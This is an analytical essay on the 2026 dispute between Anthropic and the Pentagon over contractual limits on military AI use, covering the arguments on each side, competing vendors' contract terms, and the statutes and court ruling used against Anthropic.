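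Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity, starting with the data systems that feed military AI. They admit this would be expensive and inefficient at first. Rebuilding would restore public control over the technology, but it would also remove the vendor as an outside check, leaving the law as the main limit on how officials use it.

### Freedom of contract

Scott Alexander defends Anthropic mainly because both sides were free to say no. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he agrees that the Pentagon may reasonably refuse to be bound by contract clauses, "in which case it shouldn't sign contracts tying its hands." He finds it unreasonable to sign, demand a change afterwards and threaten to destroy the company if it will not agree. Russ Roberts, who interviewed Ball, compared the limits to the conditions on any consumer product, where a customer who objects can buy something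 else.

Ball thinks private property is at stake. He imagines the military asking Google for individual search records from around the world, to use however it likes, and threatening to declare the company a supply chain risk if it objects. The government might pay for the data, but Google could not set terms or refuse to sell. He sees no difference in principle between this scenario and what the Pentagon did to Anthropic.

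The freedom-of-contract argument is persuasive against the punishment but less persuasive in favor of the limits. Two parties' freedom to agree to a term does not show that the term is wise, or that public policy belongs in a contract. The Pentagon has freedom of contract too, and can insist on "any lawful use" as a condition of buying. Nearly everyone on Anthropic's side accepts this, including Amodei, who called the choice of contractors the Pentagon's "prerogative." The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, estimates that the contract brought in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so simply canceling it would have done the company little harm.

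Ball takes this last point seriously. When Roberts asked him to make the Pentagon's case, he said the Pentagon believes "a private party can't do public policy through contracting," however many competitors the vendor has. He thinks that in 2024 Anthropic should have refused to sell the military anything until Congress passed laws on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic would then have been refusing to sell rather than setting conditions on a sale, and the democratic argument hardly applies to a refusal.

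It would also have had serious drawbacks. The military would have gone without a model it considered excellent, and might have bought a worse one with no limits. The wait for a law could have been long, since Ball himself calls the idea of passing one "increasingly a joke" in present-day America. The ban may push other companies toward the same choice anyway. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow* suggests that the ban's obvious lesson for other AI companies is never to work with the military in any capacity.

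### The maker's knowledge

Amodei bases his claim to be heard partly on expertise. Pirate Wires quotes him telling CBS News that, for the moment, "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line." Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a more modest version of the point to DefenseScoop. She said that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways" and that a maker therefore has good reason to ask what a customer is trying to do and how to help it do that safely. She hoped Anthropic had been asking only this after the Maduro raid.

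Everyone benefits when a vendor shares what it knows about its product, and a vendor that hid a serious defect would deserve blame for the resulting harm. But a vendor that knows how its product fails doesn't necessarily know which risks are worth taking. A commander might accept an unreliable defense against incoming missiles because the alternative is no defense. Amodei can say how often Claude misreads an image, but he has no special insight into how many mistakes are tolerable when a base is under attack.

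A contract could use both kinds of knowledge. The vendor would explain in writing why it considers the model unfit for a certain use. To go ahead anyway, the Pentagon would need a named official to accept the risk in a signed statement, with a copy sent to the congressional committees that oversee the military. The decision would stay with someone who answers to elected leaders, and that person could not later claim ignorance of the risk. Anthropic might still refuse to take part, since Amodei wrote that it would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America’s warfighters and civilians at risk," but its refusal would then rest on conscience rather than expertise.

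Expertise is an even weaker justification for the surveillance limit. Anthropic probably understands better than most members of Congress how easily a model can assemble a profile of someone from scattered records, and it should tell them. But whether the government should be allowed to do this is a question about privacy and power, and an AI developer's opinion on that counts no more than anyone else's.

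### Conscience

Alexander rejects the charge that patriotic companies ought to support the military, arguing that citizens owe the country only obedience to its laws. Those laws protect freedom of conscience, so nobody has a further duty to help with what they believe is an attack on ordinary people's freedom. He writes that if the Pentagon found a law that compelled Anthropic to help, the company's staff should either obey or practice civil disobedience and accept the punishment.

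This is a strong defense of refusing to sell but a weaker defense of selling with conditions, since a pacifist's right to refuse to fight doesn't include a right to tell the army how to fight. Still, armies have accepted conditional service. In World War II, thousands of American conscientious objectors served as medics without carrying weapons. They claimed no authority over the rest of the army, and Anthropic could say the same about its two limits, which left the Pentagon free to do the excluded work with other tools.

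However, the medics served on those terms because Congress had provided for it, and no law requires the Pentagon to accommodate a company's scruples. A company's conscience is also more complicated than a person's. Anthropic has investors and thousands of customers, and its leaders may hold their principles sincerely while also benefiting from them. Michael told Pirate Wires, without offering proof, that the company publicized the dispute to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who dislike Trump. But Anthropic's objection could still be right even if its motives were mixed, as could the democratic argument despite the Pentagon's annoyance with the company.

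### The charge of hypocrisy

For years, people who worry about AI safety have asked governments to oversee AI companies. When many of them sided with Anthropic, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favored government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin, who says he is "absolutely" one of the people who called for oversight, spent part of an episode answering him.

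He replies that Andreessen has reduced a complicated subject to a single scale, from less government control to more. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety, he says, and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to let people through. Similarly, someone can want safety standards for training powerful models without wanting the Pentagon to force a company to drop a limit on surveillance.

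Wiblin also admits that people sometimes have to choose between the procedure they think best and the result they want. For example, he might believe that cities should decide what developers can build, yet strongly disapprove of a mayor who blocks all new housing. He doesn't think it is hypocritical to weigh the procedure against the result.

This answers Andreessen's version of the charge, because a general rule that legislators debate and apply to every company is quite different from an ultimatum to one supplier. But anyone who has argued that private companies should not make the major decisions about AI must still explain why Anthropic may make these two. The best available answer is that the limits are temporary substitutes for laws that do not exist yet. Anyone who gives that answer should be willing to drop the limits once Congress acts, even if Congress allows more than Anthropic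 would like.

The government also faces accusations of inconsistency. In a passage Zvi quotes, Ball described its threats as "the strictest regulations of AI being considered by any government on Earth," from an administration that is proud of opposing AI regulation.

Michael, in turn, accuses AI companies of hypocrisy. He told Pirate Wires that they buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, and asked why the Pentagon could not do the same. The question is uncomfortable for Anthropic, which needs enormous amounts of text to train Claude. But Americans have reason to fear data collection by the government more, because Anthropic cannot arrest them, revoke their security clearances or put them on a watch list.

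### Why trust a chief executive instead?

Thompson says he does not trust Amodei's judgment on national security or on AI. If someone must hold such power, he would rather it were the US government. Supporters of Anthropic can reply that the limits did not require much trust, because they gave Amodei no power to start a surveillance program or launch a weapon. Claude could lawfully take part in either only if both the government and the company agreed, and requiring two parties to consent is an old precaution against the abuse of power.

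The value of a vendor's veto depends on how harmful the blocked use would have been. A company that refuses to support a surveillance program may protect millions of people, while one that refuses to support a missile defense system may get soldiers killed. Supporters of vendor limits therefore need to defend particular limits rather than rely on a general preference for more vetoes.

Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to back AI companies' limits on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. This makes it hard to claim that Anthropic was defying the public. But a poll does not give Amodei a mandate, and respondents who like his limits might not like another executive's.

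Musk's defense-only rule for Starlink was also a vendor's limit on military use, and his reasons may have seemed as conscientious to him as Amodei's did to Amodei. A principle that lets Anthropic rule out mass surveillance would let another company rule out aid to a particular ally. It would also let a company drop a good limit as soon as its owner changed his mind, since executives don't answer to voters for either decision.

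Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) advises the public not to rely on either side. It says that people who find certain military uses of AI unacceptable should seek laws against them, and that those who object to the government bullying a supplier should seek stronger legal protections in procurement. Until such laws exist, a limit in a contract lasts only as long as the vendor insists on it and the Pentagon cannot get the same service from a competitor.

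## What other vendors agreed to, and whether one refusal matters

The Pentagon had found another supplier before it gave Anthropic its ultimatum. By February 23, 2026, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, xAI had signed an agreement to put its model, Grok, on the military's classified networks, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Claude had been the only model on those networks, and xAI accepted the "all lawful use" term that Anthropic was refusing. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban, and Google signed one in late April. The Pentagon then announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of AI on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Some of the eight, such as Nvidia and Oracle, are better known for chips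 or cloud servers than for AI models.

So Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without a supplier. It could still have mattered if the other vendors got similar limits, or if switching was slow and expensive enough to make the Pentagon compromise.

The vendors' terms differ because each company negotiated its own. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that companies routinely restrict what the government may do with their products. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the vendor's standard terms are the starting point. But in 2025 the Pentagon dealt with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI through "other transactions," which are flexible agreements for research and prototypes that fall outside the usual procurement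 rules. These agreements have no default terms, so a vendor gets whatever limits it can negotiate.

### OpenAI's contract

In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, a post dated February 28, 2026, OpenAI published extracts from its contract and named three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. But the extracts begin by letting the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes," and the restrictions that follow mostly refer to existing law.

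The model may not independently direct an autonomous weapon "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause allows the Pentagon to use a weapon that fires without that approval. On surveillance, the original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied this limit to the Fourth Amendment and other authorities under which agencies already buy such information.

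Tillipman reads the extracts as not giving OpenAI the right Anthropic had wanted, a free-standing right to forbid a lawful use. She still thinks the language has some value. OpenAI normally could not go to court over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but if the government has promised OpenAI in a contract to respect those rights, the company can treat a violation as a breach of contract.

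Critics quickly pointed out that the deal still seemed to allow mass surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approached Michael and that the two sides agreed to amend the contract, but had not formally signed the new language by March 3. OpenAI published two additional clauses. Under one, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals," consistent with applicable laws. In the other, the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, even with personal data it has bought.

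The second clause appears to go beyond the law, since agencies can currently buy this data and search it without a warrant. It is also close to what Anthropic reportedly failed to get a few days earlier, when its talks broke down over bulk data. A government lawyer could still argue for a narrower reading. "Consistent with applicable laws" might mean that the contract prohibits only what the law does. "Intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave out data about Americans that an agency picks up while spying on foreigners. And an analyst who used the model to search millions of location records for a pattern might say he was not tracking anyone until he singled out a person. Anthropic's clause on the "analysis of bulk acquired data" would have covered that search.

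OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That would exclude some of the agencies most likely to use it for mass surveillance. But the clauses OpenAI published do not include this promise, so it is hard to know how firmly it binds the Pentagon.

OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules on surveillance and weapons, even if the government loosens them later. Tillipman finds limited support for this in the extracts. The extracts cite the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the effect depends on wording that OpenAI has not published. The guest post on Astral Codex Ten argues that contract law doesn't usually work this way. The date also appears only in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without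 a date. The question is urgent because Trump ordered an update to the directive in June, and loosening the directive could also loosen the contract's limits.

### Control through the cloud

OpenAI relies at least as much on how it supplies the model as on the contract. Claude Gov ran on partners' platforms, where Anthropic could not see what the military was doing with it. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, with a "safety stack" over which it keeps "full discretion." The stack includes classifiers, programs that check how people use the model. OpenAI employees with security clearances also take part, and the company says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

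If that is accurate, OpenAI has more practical control over the Pentagon's use of its model than Anthropic had, even though Anthropic's contract was stricter. Tillipman finds this ironic because the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic was that a private company should not constrain the military. She also sees a conflict in the deal, which lets the Pentagon use the model for any lawful purpose but lets OpenAI decide what its safety stack blocks. If the stack blocks a lawful request, nothing in the published text settles whose decision prevails.

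Keeping the model in the cloud also does less to prevent autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on an edge device, meaning a computer on or near the weapon. But a model on a distant server could choose targets for a group of drones as long as their radio links held.

Records that The Intercept got through a lawsuit support part of OpenAI's account. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's deals with all four vendors. Under an amendment dated February 27, OpenAI engineers work inside the military and help its staff use the model, including at the combatant commands that run American operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which might explain who controls the safety stack.

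*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract, found in the records, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates." A government lawyer told The Intercept that this was the signed contract, but withdrew the statement a few hours later. OpenAI says it was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon took it out. Even by that account, the Pentagon had asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

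The records are a little awkward for Anthropic too, because all four companies agreed in July 2025 to work on refining their models for several areas, including "autonomous systems." Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the close collaboration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. But Anthropic's agreement is compatible with its limits, since "autonomous systems" can include unarmed ones and Amodei had offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable.

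### Google and xAI

Google's classified contract seems weaker than OpenAI's. It allows the Pentagon to use Gemini, Google's model, for "any lawful government purpose," according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The Next Web, a technology news site, quotes a clause saying that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for," mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The clause expressly includes target selection, so it would apply to the command software that OpenAI's argument about edge devices does not address.

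But it may not bind the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* cites Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, who thinks the phrase has no legal weight, so the Pentagon could go ahead with the uses Google calls unwelcome without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of NYU's Brennan Center adds that "appropriate human oversight" need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Another clause denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making."

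Google reportedly also gave up technical control by agreeing to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly objected that Google "can't veto usage."

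About 600 Google employees had asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, because Google would not be able to find out how the military was using its models. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Gov, and stricter wording would not have solved it. Around the same time, Google did quietly leave a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. A vendor can avoid a project it dislikes by withdrawing in this way, without putting any limit in a contract.

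Much less is public about xAI's terms. In February an official told Axios that one company had accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, and another source identified it as xAI (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Nobody has published a clause restricting what the Pentagon can do with Grok. The Intercept found no oversight section in its records for xAI or Google, but as of September the government had not handed over their contracts for classified networks, which might contain one.

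The table sets the known terms beside those that Anthropic wanted to keep.

| Vendor | What the terms rule out | Do they go beyond the law? | Who interprets them? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused by the Pentagon) | Mass surveillance of Americans, including analysis of bulk data; lethal autonomous warfare | Yes | Disputed; Anthropic could grant exceptions | Anthropic could complain, sue or stop supplying new versions |
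| OpenAI | Deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data; directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Probably on purchased data; not on weapons | Unclear; OpenAI says it controls the safety stack | OpenAI says it could end the contract, but has not published the procedure |
| Google | Possibly nothing; the contract discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight | No, on Bullock's reading | The government, for lawful operations | Probably no breach to act on |
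| xAI | No known limit beyond the law | None known | Unknown, presumably the Pentagon | Unknown |

OpenAI's right to end the contract may be less useful than it sounds. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company usually has to keep working while it disputes a breach with the government. OpenAI may have negotiated something better, since agreements known as "other transactions" are exempt from the usual rules. But Tillipman notes that OpenAI has not said how much notice it must give, or whether the Pentagon would first get a chance to correct the violation.

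Anthropic's refusal probably helped OpenAI get its surveillance clauses. Scientific American reports that, after a backlash inside and outside the company, OpenAI hurriedly added the surveillance protections Anthropic had advocated. Without the public fight, far fewer people would have examined the contract. So a vendor that loses a contract can still improve the terms its competitor accepts.

But the improvement didn't spread. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but two months later Google accepted weaker ones, perhaps because it didn't ask for more. The Pentagon had also meant the dispute to influence the other vendors. Before the ban, an official admitted to Axios that fighting Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for its negotiations with them.

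### Three earlier refusals

Google tried to limit a military customer before Anthropic did. In 2018 it declined to renew its Project Maven contract after a revolt in which several employees resigned, Fortune (2026) recounts, and it pledged never to use its AI for weapons or surveillance. Leaving the project did not restrict how the Pentagon could use Google's software, and the pledge would last only as long as Google chose to keep it. Palantir took over, and its Maven system later helped select targets in the war with Iran. Google dropped its pledge in 2025, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms the following year, Google was one of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

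Employees forced Google out of Maven, but a researcher at the company told Fortune that this kind of internal pressure is now harder to organize because automation is reducing staff across the industry.

SpaceX had far more power over Ukraine near Crimea in 2022. It ran the satellite network, so it could enforce its defense-only rule for Starlink by providing no connection where Ukraine planned to attack. Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to, so that operation failed. But the refusal didn't end Ukraine's campaign or its dependence on SpaceX. Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones in late October and kept using Starlink at the front. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract with SpaceX to provide the service to Ukraine.

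Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli intelligence unit is closer to Anthropic's, because it was about mass surveillance. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company checked its own business records, without looking at the unit's data, and found evidence for parts of the report. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had by then moved the recordings elsewhere and was planning to use Amazon's cloud.

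Microsoft could enforce its terms because it ran the servers, which is also the basis of OpenAI's confidence. But Microsoft did not learn what the unit was doing by running them, and it acted only after journalists found out. OpenAI says it checks how people use its model, so it might notice a violation sooner, but journalists are much less likely to discover one on a classified network.

In all three cases the customer found a way to continue. The vendor's refusal ended its own involvement and sometimes caused a delay, which may matter a lot to people whose calls a government is recording or whose homes it might bomb. Because these are only the famous cases, they may make refusal look less effective than it is. If a military quietly dropped a project because no company would work on it, the public might never hear of it.

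### The cost of replacing Claude

The Pentagon found companies that wanted to replace Claude sooner than it could make the switch. Before the ban, a senior official had conceded to Axios that losing Claude would be massively disruptive. Air Force Times reported that in March, after Pentagon staff were ordered to stop using Claude, some went back to Microsoft Excel for work Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. They also lost Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool popular with the Pentagon's software developers. One official called the change wasteful but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this." Another said developers were frustrated but should not have relied on a single tool.

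The Pentagon was still using Claude at the end of April. According to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary, sources told the BBC that it remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. The BBC reported on October 5, 220 days after the ban, that the Pentagon had stopped. A former defense official told the BBC that these systems are not plug-and-play and that removing one would be painful. Some of the delay presumably came from testing the replacements.

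*Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April, generals and combatant commanders were calling small defense AI startups. On August 31, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the platform where Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

No public figures show what the switch cost or whether the military's work suffered. Michael told reporters in September that the transition had "been great." Around the same time, another official told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's restrictions, which kept users from building AI agents or connecting the model to their email, so the comparison is better evidence about the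 Pentagon's software than about its new models.

Seven months of disruption could have given Anthropic considerable leverage, but to use it, the company would have had to threaten to cut off the military during a war. Amodei instead promised to keep supplying Claude until the Pentagon had moved to another provider. That was probably the responsible choice, and it protected Anthropic from the charge that it had endangered troops. It also meant that the refusal put little immediate pressure on the Pentagon, which had to pay for the switch but did not have to go without a model in the meantime.

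A vendor that refuses now will have even less leverage. The Pentagon has several models on its classified networks, and Michael says having more than one is his top priority. If one company objects to a use, officials can move the work to another company's model that is already there.

### Refusing together

Anthropic's position would have been stronger if its competitors had turned down the same terms. In late February, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to stand with Anthropic. They argued that the Pentagon was counting on each company to fear the others would give in. More than 900 Google employees publicly supported Anthropic's limits, according to The Decoder.

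When vendors decide separately, the Pentagon can be likely to find a supplier even if each vendor will probably refuse. Suppose there are four vendors, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41 percent, which leaves the Pentagon a 59 percent chance of finding a supplier. With eight vendors, the chance that all refuse falls to 17 percent. Real companies also watch one another, and each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the companies that remain.

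An agreement among vendors to refuse would solve this problem as long as everyone kept to it. Even then, the Pentagon could use open-source models, which a customer can run on its own computers and a vendor cannot take back. Reflection, one of the companies that signed an agreement for the classified networks, makes such models, according to the German broadcaster DW. So a joint refusal would probably leave the military with worse AI rather than none. It would matter most when the leading vendors were far ahead of everyone else.

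In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, speaking for themselves, not their companies. They argued that until laws on the subject exist, developers' contractual and technical limits are an important safeguard against catastrophic misuse. They added that if the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have canceled the contract and bought from another leading company.

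These two arguments are hard to reconcile. The second is a good reason not to punish Anthropic, since the Pentagon had other suppliers. But if the Pentagon can buy the same service without the limit, the limit is a weak safeguard. It would be strong only if all the leading vendors insisted on it, so that the Pentagon couldn't go to a competitor.

That is also why a joint refusal is objectionable. Officials can turn to another supplier if one vendor refuses, but if every capable vendor does, they can no longer choose whether to use AI for that purpose, and a few executives have in effect written a rule for the whole military. The complaint that nobody elected those executives is then much stronger. They could use the same power to raise prices, or to deny AI to an operation that most voters support.

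An agreement among vendors might also be illegal, because the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from conspiring to restrain trade. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay, and the city soon gave in. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal, although the lawyers argued that better pay would improve their clients' representation.

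AI companies could answer that they were asking for a limit on use, not for money. But in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld an order against dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, even though the dentists said they were protecting patients. The AI companies' case would be different enough that they might win, but they would be taking a serious risk because the Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, is part of the same executive branch they would be refusing to supply.

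Vendors may still reach the same decision independently, and they may jointly ask the government for better rules. OpenAI took a cautious step in that direction when it asked the Pentagon to give every company the same terms. The Pentagon told OpenAI in March that it planned to set up a working group with AI companies and cloud providers. If the group produced a standard contract with a limit on surveillance, no vendor would lose business by insisting on that limit, but the Pentagon would first have to agree to it.

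## How the government can punish or compel a vendor

A vendor that insists on a limit the Pentagon rejects can lose more than the contract. Between late February and early March 2026, officials used or threatened five measures against Anthropic: buying from someone else, ending its existing contracts, excluding it from sensitive systems, forbidding other contractors to deal with it, and forcing it to supply its product. They had clear legal authority for the first two, disputed authority for the exclusion and the threatened compulsion, and no authority to forbid other contractors to deal with Anthropic.

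### Buying elsewhere and ending a contract

The government may choose its suppliers much as a private buyer does, a principle the Supreme Court set out in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). Congress has since required agencies to open most contracts to competition, but an agency still decides what it needs. If the Pentagon needs a model it can use for any lawful purpose, it can turn down one that comes with Anthropic's two limits.

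Most federal contracts also let the government end them for its own convenience, without accusing the vendor of anything. The agency pays for work already done and reasonable closing costs, but not for the vendor's expected future profits. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an "other transaction," a flexible type of agreement, so its own terms would determine what the Pentagon owed.

The Constitution limits an agency's reasons for ending a contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said his county had dropped him because he kept criticizing its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, although courts must weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer. At a hearing in the Anthropic case, the government's lawyer was asked whether an agency could end a contract purely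 to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Lin thought the answer was plainly no.

If the Pentagon had stopped there, Anthropic would have had little to sue over, and it had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The government's best reason for going further was that Claude might still reach government systems through a subcontractor's product. But Michael's memorandum did not mention this reason, and Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already seem to deal with unwanted subcontractors.

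### Excluding a supplier

Agencies normally bar a company from future federal work through a procedure called debarment. The agency must have a cause, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract, and must give the company notice and a chance to respond. Purchasing regulations forbid using debarment as a punishment. A debarment usually lasts no more than three years, during which other contractors generally may not give the company subcontracts worth more than $45,000, except for ordinary commercial products. Nobody had shown that Anthropic broke its contract, so the Pentagon would have struggled to find a cause.

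The Pentagon relied instead on two statutes that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. In 2010, Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it worried that the globalization of the computer industry had left the military open to attack through its suppliers. To exclude a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. The Pentagon's regulations require him to get a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence first.

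Section 3252 does not give the supplier a hearing. Lin presumed that Congress left one out because it had foreign saboteurs in mind, most of whom have no constitutional right to a hearing.

Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures will not be enough. But the agency must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before acting. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency may act first and hear from the supplier as soon as practicable.

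The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar terms, but small differences in wording mattered a great deal in court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Federal agencies generally |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | A wider range of information technology |
| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
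| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its information |
| Does the supplier get a hearing first? | The statute does not require one | Yes, except in urgent cases |
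| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 was harder to use against Anthropic than Section 4713 because it contains the word "adversary," and Anthropic is an American company that stated its terms openly. Section 4713 omits that word but keeps "sabotage" and "maliciously," and the D.C. Circuit's judges disagreed about whether those words narrow the vaguer phrase that follows them.

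### Forbidding contractors to deal with a vendor

Both statutes let the Pentagon keep a supplier out of work that contractors do for the Pentagon, but neither lets it control what those contractors do for anyone else. Hegseth went beyond this limit in his February 27 post, which he used to tell every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, the post would have barred a company that sold food to Army bases from using Claude to write its advertisements. Amazon and Google, which sell to the Pentagon, would have had to stop renting Anthropic the computers it needs to run Claude.

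Congress can impose a ban nearly this broad. In 2018 it passed a law that named the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE and barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on their equipment, even where the equipment has nothing to do with the government's contract. But Hegseth had no comparable law, as the government's lawyers later admitted.

### Compelling supply under the Defense Production Act

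Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and must periodically renew most of it. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defense and perform them ahead of its other orders. Willfully disobeying is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. In March 2020 Trump invoked the act to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid-19 patients.

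The president needs a statute of this kind to compel a company. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep a strike from interrupting war production, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not do so on his own authority.

It is much less clear that the government could use the act to remove Anthropic's two limits, because requiring a company to fill the Pentagon's orders first is different from requiring it to change what it sells. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale," or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms and that it had never sold Claude Gov without the limits. The government could have answered that the statute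 contains no such exceptions, and that a regulation written for steel and machine parts should not let a software company opt out of national defense.

The Pentagon's case for using the Defense Production Act would have been strongest if it had asked only to be free of the contract clause. It already had a working copy of Claude Gov, and the limits on that copy were contractual, so Anthropic would not have had to build anything. An order to train a new model with fewer refusals would have raised harder questions. The act does not cover employment contracts, so the government could not have used it to force Anthropic's engineers to keep working. Anthropic could also have argued that choosing a model's values is a form of speech, which the government may not dictate. The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the act, so no court has had to decide these questions.

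Hegseth's two threats did not strictly contradict each other, though Amodei objected that they treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger. A military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, for example when the only factory making a vital part belongs to a company with ties to an enemy. But forcing an unwilling Anthropic to keep supplying Claude would have increased the danger of hidden changes that the Pentagon said it feared. Lin treated the threat to compel the company as evidence that officials did not really believe it was a saboteur.

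The six-month phase-out raises a milder version of the same problem. It is hard to reconcile with Michael's March claim that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude around the time of a military operation. Replacing software takes time, so a gradual removal is consistent with a modest long-term risk.

### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin decided the California case without a trial because she found no factual dispute that required one. She reviewed Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

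Lin began with free speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been discussing how far the government should go in using advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern even when a contract is at stake.

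Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words as evidence of their motive. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling." In his memorandum, Michael complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and listed its hostility in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Trump and Hegseth also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had made the required findings, which she thought made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

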